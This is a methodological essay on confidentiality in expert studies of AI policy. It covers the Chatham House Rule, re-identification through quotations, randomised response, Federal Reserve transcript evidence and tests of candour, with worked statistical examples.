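People use "anonymous", "confidential" and "off the record" loosely, so a promise to experts should specify who can connect a name with an answer.

| Rule | Can the researchers connect names with answers? | Can other participants? | What readers learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the record | Yes | Yes | Who said what |
| Named participants, unattributed answers | Yes | Only if they heard the answers | Who took part and what the group said |
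| Chatham House Rule | Yes, if they were present | Yes, everyone at the meeting | What people said, but not who spoke or attended |
| Confidential | Yes | No | Answers without names |
| Anonymous to peers | Yes | No, though they read the answers | Answers without names |
| Anonymous | No | No | Answers without names |

A study can combine these rules. In MIT's Delphi study, for example, many participants became named co-authors, but the published comments carry no names. This would suit an expert who wants credit for taking part and fears only being quoted by name, but not one whose employer had not approved the work.

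Interviews can't be anonymous, because the interviewer knows whom they are talking to. *A Worked Example of Qualitative Descriptive Design*, a guide for new researchers, distinguishes confidentiality, where researchers keep what they know to themselves, from anonymity, where even they can't link an answer to a person. An online survey can be anonymous, but not if each participant gets a personal link or has to enter a job title that only one person holds. If the survey is anonymous, the researchers can't ask what an unclear answer meant, check that nobody answered twice or delete the answers of someone who later withdraws.

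A promise of confidentiality requires more trust, so it should name everyone who will have access. A second interviewer, a transcription company and an editor may all handle an interview, and any of them could know the participant. Tsindos's *Confidentiality and privacy* defines the standard promise as keeping identifying information within the research team unless the participant specifically agrees otherwise. Participants should also know the exceptions. The UK Statistics Authority's *Ethical considerations associated with Qualitative Research methods* advises researchers to explain, before people consent, any moral or legal duty that might require them to pass on what they hear. In an AI study, the team should decide beforehand what it would do if an engineer described a dangerous incident that the company had concealed.

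### The Chatham House Rule

Chatham House, an international affairs research institute in London, adopted its rule in 1927. Under the current wording, published on its website, people at a meeting may use the information they receive but may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speakers or any other participant. An organiser can apply the rule to all or part of a meeting, and the meeting doesn't have to take place at Chatham House.

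The Chatham House Rule used to also bar participants from mentioning that they had received the information at a Chatham House meeting (Chatham House, 2001). Chatham House has since dropped that clause, possibly in the revision that an archived Wikipedia article, *Chatham House Rule*, dates to 2002. Someone can now say "I heard at a retreat on AI safety that two labs are considering a joint audit", as long as the sentence doesn't reveal who was there.

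Chatham House's *Code of conduct* recommends the Rule for meetings where people might hold back because of their ties to an employer, a government, a party or an ideology. Since some participants may not understand the Rule, it advises organisers to read it out in full or send it in advance, make clear from the outset which parts of the meeting it covers, and record the agreement in writing. For discussions that need more protection, participants can speak off the record, which Chatham House defines to mean that nobody may use the information for publication. Off-the-record remarks are of little use to a study meant to publish experts' views, but an expert can still speak off the record to explain a remark that would otherwise be misleading.

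The Chatham House Rule has no legal force of its own. Chatham House can expel a member who breaks it or refuse to invite a guest again, but it takes no responsibility for breaches at other organisations' events. Its 2001 guidance said that the Rule depends on "being seen as morally binding" at those events. Organisers who need stronger protection can ask participants to sign a confidentiality agreement, though some would want a lawyer to read it first and others would wonder why the organisers thought it necessary.

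The Rule also hides nothing from the other people in the room. Suppose an expert at a retreat says that the field's largest funder has spent its money badly, and an employee of that funder is sitting across the table. The employee may not tell anyone who said it, but the Rule explicitly allows participants to use what they hear. Nothing in it would stop the employee from remembering the remark when the expert next applied for a grant. This matters for a workshop like the Peregrine retreat, whose host also chose safety projects to support. The Rule protects participants well if they mainly fear readers and journalists, but those who fear somebody on the guest list should give their awkward answers in a private interview or on an unsigned form.

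In *On the Chatham House Rule*, someone who had been to several meetings held under the rule writes that many other participants didn't know they had to keep the guest list secret. The writer had broken this requirement repeatedly, once by forwarding an email about travel arrangements that showed everyone's address. Attendance is harder to keep secret than quotations because it comes up in ordinary conversation. If somebody asks whether you know a certain researcher, and you met only at such a meeting, even refusing to answer reveals something. The writer proposes keeping attendance secret only for people who request it, but admits that this could single them out.

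Reports on expert studies often list participants' employers, but it is doubtful whether this complies with the Chatham House Rule. The Peregrine project worked under the Rule, yet Schons's web page names METR and other organisations whose staff took part. One could argue that the Rule protects only the affiliations of particular people, which a list of employers doesn't reveal. The guidance reproduced in the Ammonia Energy Association's *Chatham House Rule* (2024) gives this reading some support. It emphasises the spirit of the Rule, which is to do nothing that identifies who said what, and accepts that organisers sometimes need to name speakers to publicise a meeting.

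But the Rule also protects the affiliation of participants who never spoke. Revealing where a silent participant works can't attribute a statement to them, so this part of the Rule must be about attendance itself. A sentence such as "staff of METR took part" reveals at least one participant's affiliation, and the same guidance rules out publishing a list of attendees. On a plain reading, a list of participants' employers breaks the Rule unless the participants have agreed to it.

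Listing participants' employers in a report breaches the Chatham House Rule. This may do no harm if the employer has thousands of staff, but a small nonprofit or government office may have only two or three people whom anyone would invite, so readers could guess who took part. Since a report should still disclose who employs the participants, the simplest solution is to state the exception in the invitation: "We follow the Chatham House Rule, except that our report will list the organisations where participants work." Anyone who objects can then ask the team to leave their employer out, or decline.

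### How a quotation can identify its speaker

Removing names is often not enough to hide who said something. Suppose a team interviews 48 experts, including 15 who work at AI labs, three of them at the same lab. The report quotes a "lab employee" as saying, "We cut the second round of safety tests from six weeks to nine days to meet the launch date." If only people at that lab know about the nine days, a reader from the lab can exclude the other 45 experts. For that reader, the anonymity set, meaning the people who could plausibly have made the statement, has shrunk from 48 to three.

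How much an attribution to "someone at the lab" helps a reader identify the speaker depends on what else the reader knows. The people best able to do so are often those the speaker has most reason to fear. A journalist without a list of participants learns only that someone at the lab talked. The speaker's manager may know who took part, perhaps because all three participants from the lab asked for permission, and may also know that only one of them worked on the tests, which would reduce the anonymity set to one. Even if it stayed at three, the manager could question all of them.

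Quotations also reveal more when readers can combine them. Many reports label speakers "P1", "P2" and so on, to show that the quotations come from different people. Suppose P17 describes the shortened tests on one page and mentions having worked for a regulator on another. If only one of the three lab employees has done so, readers can identify P17 and attribute every other P17 quotation to that person, including an opinion on licensing that contained no clues. *Rethinking success, integrity, and culture in research (part 2)* addresses this danger in its interviews with people in the small research system of Flanders. It omits identifying details but acknowledges that readers might still recognise someone from a quotation.

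Sometimes a reader can learn a person's opinion without working out which answer that person gave. If a table shows that all three participants from one lab favour a pause, their manager knows what each of them thinks, even though each answer could have come from any of the three. Readers can also get this information by subtraction. If a report says that 20 of the 48 experts favour a pause, and that 17 do when the three people from that lab are left out, readers can work out that all three favour one. A minimum group size reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because a group of ten can also be unanimous.

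### Remedies and what they cost the reader

The most common remedy is to use a broader label. For *Welcoming is not a verb, it's a methodology*, a study of people who work with migrants in South Africa, the researchers considered each person's role, employer and quotations together, because facts that are harmless alone can identify someone when combined. They then described roles and sectors more broadly. In the AI example, replacing "lab employee" with "expert" would restore the anonymity set to 48 if the quotation itself contained no clues. However, readers would no longer know that the criticism came from inside a lab, which may have been the main reason to believe it.

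Researchers can also remove the clue or paraphrase the quotation. "One expert said that commercial deadlines had shortened safety testing" is much safer than the original sentence, because it could describe many companies. But it is weaker evidence, because readers can't tell whether the tests lost a day or five weeks, or whether the expert saw it happen or heard about it secondhand. Careless rewording can also change the meaning, and nobody outside the team can check the paraphrase against the original.

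Researchers can ask participants to approve their quotations, since participants know much more about the risks of being identified. An engineer, for example, will recognise a detail that only four people know. But people often regret being frank. Someone who said that their employer "should not be allowed to train the next model" may change this to "would benefit from additional oversight", and readers won't know that a stronger version existed. Researchers can limit this by asking participants to mark identifying details rather than edit the text, and by reporting how many quotations were withdrawn or softened. They should also set a deadline and agree with participants beforehand whether silence counts as approval.

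Storing answers apart from names protects against theft, leaks and snooping by colleagues. *Challenges and Opportunities of Public Health Professionals in Nepal* removed identifying information from its transcripts and stored them apart from contact details, in an encrypted Google Drive folder with restricted access. Participants from Google DeepMind might prefer storage that Google doesn't run. Separate storage doesn't change what readers see, but if the team also destroys the key that links names to answers, nobody can go back to an expert with a question. Schuett and colleagues never created a key because they collected names and answers in separate questionnaires.

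None of these remedies works well if researchers think of it only when writing the report. An interviewer who hears a revealing detail can ask immediately, "Could I describe that as a delay of several weeks at a large company?" The expert can then agree on a version that is safe and accurate, which an editor would find much harder to produce months later.

### Randomised response

All of this requires participants to trust the researchers, but one method for questions with fixed answers does not. Peeters, Lensvelt-Mulders and Lasthuizen (2019) explain in *A Note on a Simple and Practical Randomized Response Framework* that sensitive questions lead people to refuse or evade. The method, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, adds chance to the answers so that no single answer reveals what the person thinks.

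Suppose researchers want to know how many experts favour halting the training of larger AI models. Each expert privately spins a spinner that has a 75% chance of landing on "I favour a halt" and a 25% chance of landing on "I do not favour a halt". The expert answers "true" or "false" without revealing which statement came up. An expert who answers "true" may favour a halt, or may not favour one and have got the second statement.

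Although no single answer is conclusive, the researchers can estimate the share of supporters because they know how the spinner behaves. Call the true share of supporters π and the chance of getting the first statement *p*. Supporters answer "true" when they get the first statement, and everyone else answers "true" when they get the second. The expected share of "true" answers, λ, is therefore:

λ = *p*π + (1 − *p*)(1 − π) = (1 − *p*) + (2*p* − 1)π

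Solving for π gives the estimator:

π = (λ − (1 − *p*)) / (2*p* − 1)

If 22 of 50 experts (44%) answer "true", estimated support is (0.44 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 38%. The method fails if the spinner is set at exactly 50%, because supporters and opponents would then be equally likely to answer "true" and the formula would divide by zero. Small panels can also produce impossible estimates. If only 10 of the 50 answered "true", estimated support would be −10%, which the researchers would have to report as roughly zero.

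The price of this protection is precision. The observed share of "true" answers has a variance of λ(1 − λ)/*n*, where *n* is the number of experts. To get the estimate, researchers divide by 2*p* − 1, which also magnifies the error. The standard error, which is roughly how far chance will typically move the estimate from the truth, is therefore:

√(λ(1 − λ)/*n*) / (2*p* − 1)

*Optimal Differentially Private Mechanisms for Randomised Response* (2016) gives an equivalent formula. If true support is 40%, λ is 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.45. With 50 experts using the spinner, the standard error is √(0.45 × 0.55/50) / 0.5, or about 14 percentage points. If the researchers asked directly and everyone answered honestly, the standard error would be √(0.4 × 0.6/50), or about 7 points. To get that precision with the spinner, they would need about 206 experts.

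A different spinner changes both the error and the protection:

| Chance of getting "I favour a halt" | Standard error with 50 experts | Chance that someone who answers "true" favours a halt |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (direct question) | 7 points | 100% |
| 90% | 9 points | 86% |
| 75% | 14 points | 67% |
| 60% | 35 points | 50% |

With the 75% spinner, a manager who saw an employee answer "true" should raise the probability that the employee favours a halt from 40% to 67%. The employee could still plausibly deny it, but the manager would have more reason to suspect them. A 60% spinner protects employees much better, but its error of 35 points makes the result useless for a panel of this size.

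In another version, the second statement is unrelated to the subject, such as "my coin came up heads". *Cryptographic Randomized Response Techniques* recommends this version because it has a smaller variance, but with a fair coin, the smaller variance comes from weaker protection. If experts get the sensitive statement half of the time and the coin statement otherwise, supporters answer "true" 75% of the time and opponents 25%. These rates are the same as with Warner's 75% spinner, and so is the error.

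If only one answer is dangerous, a different design can give a more precise estimate. Experts answer honestly two thirds of the time and otherwise say "true" whatever they think. The formula for unrelated questions in *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (2018) also covers this design. A "true" answer still means a 67% chance that the expert favours a halt, but the standard error falls to about 10 points. However, anyone who answers "false" definitely doesn't favour a halt. Lab staff might not mind if their employer learned this, but it could embarrass someone whose funder campaigns for a halt.

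With this method, participants don't have to trust the researchers with their answers, but they still have to trust the spinner. If a website draws the statement, a suspicious expert may wonder whether the site records it, so it is better to let people use their own coins. Two tosses give the 75% chance if any result except two heads selects the first statement. Participants also have to follow the instructions, and some may refuse to say "true" to anything about a halt, even when the coins protect them. If five of the 50 experts always answered "false" and the rest followed the rules, the expected estimate would fall from 40% to 31%, and the researchers could not tell why from the data.

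A team can judge whether the method is worth using by comparing the error it adds with the error it prevents. Suppose the team only wants to know how many of its own 50 experts favour a halt, and the true number is 20. A direct question would give the exact number if everyone were honest. With the 75% spinner, chance alone produces an error of about 12 points, or six people. The spinner is better only if at least six or seven of the 20 supporters would hide their opinion when asked directly. With 25 experts, ten of whom favour a halt, more than four would have to hide it. With 200 experts, 80 of whom favour a halt, only about 12 of the 80 would have to. Experiments on anonymity can help a team guess whether enough of its experts would hide their opinion.

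Experts at a workshop can simply write their answers on unsigned slips of paper and put them into a box. This is as precise as asking them directly and requires very little trust. It fails only if participants fear that someone will recognise their handwriting, or if the vote is unanimous, which reveals everyone's opinion. Remote participants need an online form instead, and they have to trust that it doesn't record who they are.

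A panel of about 50 can use randomised response for one or two questions if it can't hold a credible secret ballot, many participants would otherwise lie, and a rough answer is enough. A panel of 25 should hardly ever use it. With 50 people, the method could show that support for a halt is nearer 80% than 20%, which would be valuable if nobody had dared to support one openly. The estimates would be too imprecise to show that licensing is more popular than a halt if true support were 50% for licensing and 40% for a halt.

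## What anonymity does to what people say

No published experiment appears to have tested the Chatham House Rule or compared named and anonymous answers from AI experts. The relevant evidence therefore comes from other settings, mainly central banking, survey research and peer review. The committee that sets US interest rates comes closest to an expert workshop on AI, because its members are senior people who argue about policy and care what their peers think of them.

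### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

Researchers can compare what members of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) said when they thought their discussions were private with what they said when they expected the public to read them. The committee has 19 members: seven governors of the Federal Reserve in Washington and the presidents of its 12 regional banks. Staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes, and members believed that the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that the staff had kept typed transcripts all along. The Federal Reserve agreed to publish the old transcripts and later extended the policy to new ones, after a five-year delay.

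Greenspan had opposed publication, telling Congress that members would stop offering "half-thought-through, but nonetheless potentially valuable, notions". Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, tested whether publication discouraged dissent. At each meeting from 1989 to 1997, Greenspan proposed an interest rate, the other members gave their views, and the committee then voted. They found that members were less likely to disagree aloud with his proposal after 1993, even after allowing for the state of the economy and the Federal Reserve's own forecasts.

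Swank, Swank and Visser (2007), in *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*, published counts from the same data. The counts cover only voting members and exclude 1993.

| | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions given by voting members | 325 | 320 |
| Disagreed aloud with Greenspan | 48 (15%) | 27 (8%) |
| Voted against Greenspan | 35 (11%) | 13 (4%) |
| Disagreed aloud, then voted with Greenspan | 27 | 16 |

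Spoken disagreement fell by almost half, as Greenspan's warning would suggest. But dissenting votes fell even more steeply, and the transcripts should not have affected those, because the Federal Reserve had always published the votes. Something besides the transcripts probably made members agree more. Meade and Stasavage report that votes did not change once they allowed for economic conditions. This supports their explanation but also means that it depends heavily on those adjustments. They also found that members became less likely to object aloud and then vote in favour. The number who did this fell from 27 to 16, but as a share of those who objected aloud, it barely changed (56% before and 59% after).

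Some of the missing disagreement may have moved to earlier meetings. Swank and colleagues argue that a committee whose formal meetings become public will hold its real discussion beforehand. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, described the governors' Monday meetings, held the day before the FOMC met, as a far more genuine exchange than the "prepackaged presentations" that followed. The regional presidents did not attend on Mondays. Governors' spoken dissents fell from 17 to 5, while the presidents' fell only from 31 to 22, as one would expect if the governors had already argued on Monday.

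Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, doubt that earlier meetings explain much, because their results were stronger for the presidents alone. They used software to analyse the words of the 19 people who were members when the news broke. To separate the effect of publicity from changes in the economy, they compared newcomers with members who had about 20 more years in the Federal Reserve. Newcomers have more to prove, so publicity should affect them more. Lawrence Roos, a former regional president, had made the same point, saying that young colleagues with families to feed tended to be "more moderate" in opposing the governors.

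The table gives the results for the part of the meeting in which members discussed Greenspan's proposal, as percentages of the average before publication.

| | Average change, all members | Change for newcomers relative to veterans |
|---|---|---|
| Statements made | −16% | −34% |
| Questions asked | −29% | −52% |
| Numbers quoted | +45% | +78% |
| Predicted chance of not dissenting | −1% (not significant) | +3.5% |

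Newcomers spoke less often, asked far fewer questions and became slightly less likely to dissent. The software measures dissent indirectly, by predicting it from the topics a member talks about. On that measure, dissent in the committee as a whole did not change significantly, which fits poorly with Meade and Stasavage's finding.

Hansen and colleagues conclude that publicity also made newcomers prepare better, and that this mattered at least as much as their greater conformity. Before discussing the proposal, members gave prepared accounts of the economy. With publicity, newcomers quoted more numbers and covered a wider range of topics in these accounts than they had before, relative to veterans. Other members, especially Greenspan, also became more likely to take up the topics that newcomers had raised. Newcomers may have quoted more numbers only to look well prepared, but their growing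 influence on Greenspan suggests that the numbers were useful.

Publicity would probably make AI experts more cautious too, but the Federal Reserve's figures can't show by how much. Fear of publicity could silence an engineer at an AI company more than a Federal Reserve governor, because governors serve terms of up to 14 years and are hard to remove, while the engineer can lose a job or a promotion much sooner. On the other hand, the FOMC has to reach a decision and has a powerful chairman who states his view first, and an expert in a private interview has no chairman to agree with. The change at the Federal Reserve was also extreme, since members went from supposed secrecy to a word-for-word record with names. Replacing named quotations with the Chatham House Rule in a study is a smaller change.

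They do suggest that publicity helps prepared work and harms spontaneous discussion. An AI study could therefore ask experts to write short signed papers on, say, how a regulator could detect an unlicensed training run, and then have them discuss the papers confidentially. The experts would have a reason to check their facts, and could still admit in discussion that they were unsure of their conclusions. Keeping the discussion secret for only a few years may not be enough, because FOMC members changed their behaviour even though their words would stay secret for five years.

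### Promises of confidentiality in surveys

*Confidentiality assurances and response* (Singer, Von Thurn and Miller, 1995) combined the results of survey experiments in which some people received a stronger promise of confidentiality than others. Stronger promises did not improve response in general, but they improved it slightly when the questions were about sensitive matters.

A study probably doesn't need elaborate promises of anonymity to ask experts when an AI model will pass a certain test. Whether a policy question is sensitive depends on who answers it. A professor with a permanent post can call for licensing at no risk, but an employee of a company that is lobbying against licensing can't. The average effect of promising anonymity could therefore be close to zero across a panel, even if the promise makes a large difference to the few people whose answers are hardest to get. Researchers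 should analyze the answers of the most exposed participants separately, although there will usually be too few of them for a firm conclusion.

The experiments also compare different promises about the same questions, usually made by strangers the respondent will never meet again. But AI experts often know the interviewer, or know people who do. A written promise may add little for an expert who already trusts the interviewer, and may not reassure one who has heard the interviewer gossip.

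Confidentiality is easy to confuse with other things that make people open up. *The impact of anonymity on responses to sensitive questions* (Ong and Weiss, 2000) separately varied whether responses were anonymous or confidential and whether participants read that a behaviour was common or rare. Interviewers of AI experts can easily mix confidentiality with hints about what is common by accident. If an interviewer says, "This is confidential, and you'd be surprised how many people at the labs want to slow down," the expert is promised confidentiality but also learns that a certain answer is popular. A later rise in support for slowing down would then be little evidence of what confidentiality did.

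*Secure Survey Design in Organizations* is especially relevant to lab staff because it deals with people who fear retaliation for telling the truth. It compares direct questions with randomised response and with "hard garbling", in which the survey distorts some answers after participants give them. For instance, software could change a random quarter of "no" answers to "yes" before storing anything. If 20 of 50 employees favoured a halt to training larger models, the file would show about 27 or 28 in favour, and a manager who saw a "yes" could not be certain that the employee had given it. The researchers could still recover the true share by subtracting 25 percentage points from the recorded 55% and dividing by 0.75, which gives 40%.

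Theory predicted that randomised response would do no better than direct questions, because frightened people would refuse to give the incriminating answer even when a coin or spinner required it. In laboratory experiments, it did much better than direct questions, and hard garbling also beat them. Hard garbling spares participants from having to say something dangerous that they don't believe, but they have to trust the software. People can also use good protection to say things that are untrue, and the experiments produced some false accusations, which slightly biased the results.

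Complete anonymity may also make people careless. Lelkes and colleagues (2012) found that it made self-reports less accurate. People who can't be traced have less to fear from answering honestly, but they also have less reason to think carefully. This would matter most for questions that take effort, such as estimating how much an audit law would reduce the risk of a catastrophe. An expert whose first guess is 50% might arrive at 5% after a little arithmetic.

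Confidentiality avoids some of this problem because the researchers can ask for an explanation. An expert who expects the question "How did you get 50%?" will probably take more care. For estimates, promising confidentiality and following up therefore seems better than making the survey fully anonymous. Anonymity is the better choice for a yes-or-no question about whether one's employer takes safety seriously, because answering takes no effort and could get someone fired.

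### Signed reviews of scientific papers

Before publishing a paper, scientific journals ask other specialists to review it, usually without telling its authors the reviewers' names. Like AI experts, these reviewers give professional opinions in a small field and fear harming their careers, for example by offending somebody who may later judge their grant application.

*Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews* (van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues, 1999) reports a randomised trial of removing reviewers' anonymity at the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ). The journal sent each paper to two reviewers and randomly assigned them either to stay anonymous or to be identified to the paper's authors. Two editors and the paper's corresponding author then rated the quality of each review. According to a summary by ASAPbio, a nonprofit that works on scientific publishing, asking reviewers to give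 up their anonymity had no important effect on the quality of their reviews, how long they took or whether they recommended publication, but it made people significantly more likely to decline to review.

Van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans tested wider publicity in a later trial at the same journal, with 471 reviewers, 541 authors and 12 editors (*Effect on peer review of telling reviewers that their signed reviews might be posted*, 2010). A summary by EASE, an association of science editors, reports that the prospect of publication again had no important effect on the quality of reviews (2011). It may have reduced the number of willing reviewers, and those who agreed took longer.

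These trials are some evidence that experts who are willing to sign give much the same opinion as they would without signing. However, a review can be polite, thorough and well supported but leave out the reviewer's harshest doubt, and neither editors nor authors would notice the omission. The stable recommendations are more reassuring, because a frightened reviewer would presumably recommend publication more often.

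The refusals can still distort a study's result, even if everyone who takes part is honest. Suppose a team invites 100 AI experts, 40 of whom favour a halt. If the team promises confidentiality and everyone takes part, it finds 40% support. If it insists on names and ten of the supporters decline, it finds 30 supporters among 90 experts, or 33%. An experiment that tested only the people who took part would show no effect from names, because they all answered honestly.

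Reviewing a paper is also less risky than criticising an employer, because an annoyed author can do some harm but rarely controls the reviewer's salary. The results probably carry over best to university researchers commenting on technical proposals, and least well to lab staff commenting on whether their company should stop.

### The case for names

Readers can do much more with a named answer than with an anonymous one. Someone who reads that "an expert" thinks audits will fail can't tell whether the expert has carried out fifty audits or read one article about them. With a name, the reader can look up the expert's work, employer and past predictions. Other specialists can reply to the argument and, if it turns out to be wrong, treat that expert's next argument with more caution.

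Naming participants also deters some bad advice. An anonymous participant could praise an intervention their own organisation hopes to be paid for, or repeat a rumour about a competitor, and nobody outside the research team could hold them to account. EASE reports that the BMJ judged that the ethical case for open review outweighed the disadvantages, even though its trial had found no improvement in quality.

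Anonymity can also become a habit that protects people who don't need it. Albert, who often attends meetings held under the Chatham House Rule, writes that the rule has become a norm in parts of academia and civil society because it lets people from governments and companies take part. If a meeting has three such people and 30 independent academics, the academics lose credit for their ideas and readers can't check who said what. The organisers could let each speaker choose whether to be quoted by name. But if all 30 academics choose to be named, readers will know that any anonymous remark came from one of the other three.

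Conflicts of interest seem to be the strongest reason to attach names to answers, but *Anonymous Accountability* (Lukyanov and Salakhov, 2026), a theoretical paper, complicates this. It models a panel whose members submit sealed yes-or-no judgements under their own names. Each expert has a tie that favours one answer, such as income from a company, and is privately worse off for reporting evidence against that answer. The correct answer becomes known later, and each expert wants to look competent. Lukyanov and Salakhov ask what the organisers should reveal about the ties after collecting the judgements.

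They compare three policies by how much reputation an expert gains from following the evidence instead of the tie. In a large panel where almost everyone follows their tie, the gains are in these proportions:

| What readers learn about the experts' ties | Relative gain from following the evidence |
|---|---|
| Who has which tie | 1 |
| Nothing | 4 |
| Only how many experts have each tie | 5 |

Naming each expert's tie gives experts the weakest incentive to be accurate, because it gives them an excuse for mistakes. If an expert with shares in an AI company wrongly says that licensing won't work, readers who know about the shares will blame the shares and think no worse of the expert's competence. Readers who don't know about them will see the mistake as incompetence.

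Publishing only the total number of experts with each kind of tie removes the excuse and still helps readers interpret the panel's answers. Suppose six of ten experts have ties to companies that oppose licensing, and the other four have ties to groups that support it. If everyone followed their ties, six would oppose licensing. If only four do, at least two of the experts with ties to opponents must have gone against those ties, and readers learn this without finding out who they were. Lukyanov and Salakhov prove that readers can learn as much about the right answer from the totals as from a full list of who has which tie, provided the experts behave the same way under both policies.

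The model gives a reason to consider publishing totals, but it doesn't test what real experts do. It works only if outsiders don't already know the experts' ties, and anyone can look up where most AI experts work. It could still apply to shares, consulting fees and grants, which are harder to find. The main version also assumes that the truth eventually comes out. That may happen within a year for a prediction about an AI model, but it may never happen for a claim that a treaty would prevent a catastrophe.

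For most studies of AI interventions, a sensible compromise is to set the anonymity rule separately for each question. Experts can put their names to technical claims that others can check, such as how a company might hide a training run, while the researchers keep the experts' opinions about employers and funders confidential. The researchers should tell participants which rule applies to each question before the interview begins.

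### Splitting a panel at random

Since the outside evidence is so indirect, a team may want to measure how confidentiality affects its own participants. The most direct way is to assign confidentiality at random. For example, the team could tell 25 experts that it may quote them by name and another 25 that it will keep their answers confidential, then ask both groups whether they favour a halt. The team must honour the terms it gives each group, and the introduction should otherwise be the same for both.

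The team should reveal the anonymity terms only after people have agreed to take part and before the first question, and let anyone withdraw on hearing them. It can then count the withdrawals in each group. If the team puts the terms in the invitation, it can't tell whether the groups' answers differ because people changed what they said or because different people accepted, and those two effects need different remedies.

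Twenty-five people per group is very few for this purpose. To work out what the team could detect, call the share in favour *p*₁ in the named group and *p*₂ in the confidential group, with an average of *p̄*, and call the number of people in each group *n*. By the usual standard, a difference is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. To have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference, the true gap between *p*₁ and *p*₂ must be at least:

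1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)/*n*) + 0.84 × √((*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))/*n*)

The first part of the formula is the smallest observed gap that would count as significant. The second part adds a margin, because chance will make the observed gap smaller than the true one about half the time. With 30% support in the named group, 70% in the confidential group and 25 people in each, the formula gives 0.277 + 0.109, or about 39 percentage points, just under the true gap of 40.

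| People in each group | Smallest gap the team would probably detect, starting from 30% |
|---|---|
| 25 | 39 points |
| 50 | 27 points |
| 100 | 19 points |
| 200 | 13 points |

A study with 25 people per group would miss an important effect, such as confidentiality raising support from 30% to 50%, about 70% of the time. Finding no significant difference in a study that small therefore doesn't show that experts were equally candid under both rules. Detecting a change as small as the fall in spoken dissent at the Federal Reserve, from 15% to 8%, would take about 400 people per group.

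Even large studies include too few of the most exposed participants to split them into groups and compare their answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists only nine participants from the companies building the most advanced AI and 12 from government, out of 272. Comparing four of those nine with the other five could reveal only an almost complete reversal of opinion.

A study with a small panel can do better by asking each expert twice. The interviewer first asks what the expert would say on the record about a halt, then asks the same question in confidence. Comparing each expert's two answers removes the noise from differences between people. If six of 50 experts move towards a halt and none moves away, the result is statistically significant, because six changes in the same direction would happen by chance only about 3% of the time (2 × 0.5⁶). But people like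 to appear consistent, and an expert who has just opposed a halt may not want to admit to a different opinion a minute later. The interviewer could reduce this problem by putting the two questions at opposite ends of the interview.

### Other tests of candour

An easier test is to ask people, after they have answered, for permission to name them. If the team records each person's decision with their answers, it can compare those who agree with those who refuse. Suppose 35 experts agree to be named and 15 refuse, and that eight of the 35 and ten of the 15 favour a halt. A report limited to named experts would then show 23% support instead of 36%. Schuett and colleagues asked for this permission but couldn't make the comparison because they had separated names from answers. The test doesn't show what the 15 would have said if the team had insisted on names from the start.

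Researchers can also ask experts about their colleagues' views. An engineer who won't admit to favouring a halt may be willing to estimate how many colleagues privately do. If 20% of the engineers at a company say they favour a halt, but on average they think 50% of their colleagues privately do, some of them may be hiding their own view. They may also be wrong about their colleagues, since a few outspoken people can make an opinion seem common, and people who favour something often assume that others do too. Researchers can then ask how many colleagues would say so in public. If the engineers estimate that 50% privately favour a halt but only 10% would say so publicly, they at least believe that the subject is risky to talk about.

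A list experiment hides each person's answer in a total. Researchers divide the panel at random and show one group four harmless statements, such as "I have reviewed a paper this year". The other group sees the same four plus "I favour a halt to training larger models". Everyone reports only how many statements are true for them, not which ones. If the first group averages 2.1 and the second averages 2.5, the difference of 0.4 means about 40% favour a halt.

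This protects people well unless all five statements are true for them, because a total of five reveals their answer. The researchers can make that unlikely by including a statement that is true of hardly anyone on the panel. The greater problem is imprecision, because the four harmless statements add a lot of variation unrelated to a halt. If the number of harmless statements that are true for a person has a standard deviation of 1, then with 25 people in each group, the standard error is about 30 percentage points, twice that of randomised response with the same 50 people. Reducing it to 7 points would take more than 450 people in each group. List experiments can therefore work in a survey of thousands of AI researchers, but they are too imprecise for a panel of 50.

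Finally, researchers can compare what experts say privately with what they have already said in public. In the FOMC data, voting members objected aloud in closed meetings 48 times before 1993, and in 27 of those cases the member then voted with Greenspan on the record. In an AI study, a researcher could collect participants' articles, speeches and signatures on open letters, and record each person's position on licensing before reading the interviews, since reading them first would make it too easy to find contradictions.

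A difference between an expert's public and private positions doesn't prove that the public statement was insincere. The expert may have changed their mind or signed a compromise text. Someone who signed the 2026 lab employees' statement calling for tools to slow AI development, and who privately wants an immediate halt, has said nothing false in either place. The method also requires researchers to know who gave each answer. Field's survey could not have used it, because the consent form promised not to collect any personal information. Researchers can publish only totals, because listing each expert's public and private positions would break the promise that made the private answers possible.

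### Why a more radical answer may not be a more candid one

Murdoch, Simon and colleagues (2014), who compared three levels of privacy in a postal survey, note that researchers have traditionally treated higher rates of disclosure as more accurate. That assumption is reasonable when anonymous respondents report more heavy drinking, because few people invent a drinking problem. It is much less safe for opinions on AI policy, which people can have reasons to exaggerate as well as to hold back.

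An anonymous expert might call for a halt in order to push the average up, expecting others to push it down. An employee who is angry about a cancelled project might describe the whole company as reckless. Others may adapt their answers to the interviewer. For example, a lab employee talking to someone from a safety organisation may want to seem responsible, and so sound more alarmed than they would at lunch with colleagues. Promising confidentiality doesn't remove this pressure, because the interviewer still hears the answer.

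For some experts, the moderate answer is the dangerous one. The director of a group that campaigns for a moratorium may privately think that registering large training runs would be enough, but could lose donors by admitting it. When such people feel safe, their answers become less radical. Consider a panel of ten lab employees and ten campaigners:

| | Favour a halt in public | Favour a halt in private |
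|---|---|---|
| Lab employees | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Campaigners | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| **Total** | 11 of 20 | 11 of 20 |

At least ten of the 20 experts give a different answer in private than in public, yet total support is the same. A team that looked only at the total would conclude that confidentiality made no difference. The researchers should count how many people change their answer in each direction, and report lab staff and campaigners separately if the groups are large enough to keep their members anonymous.

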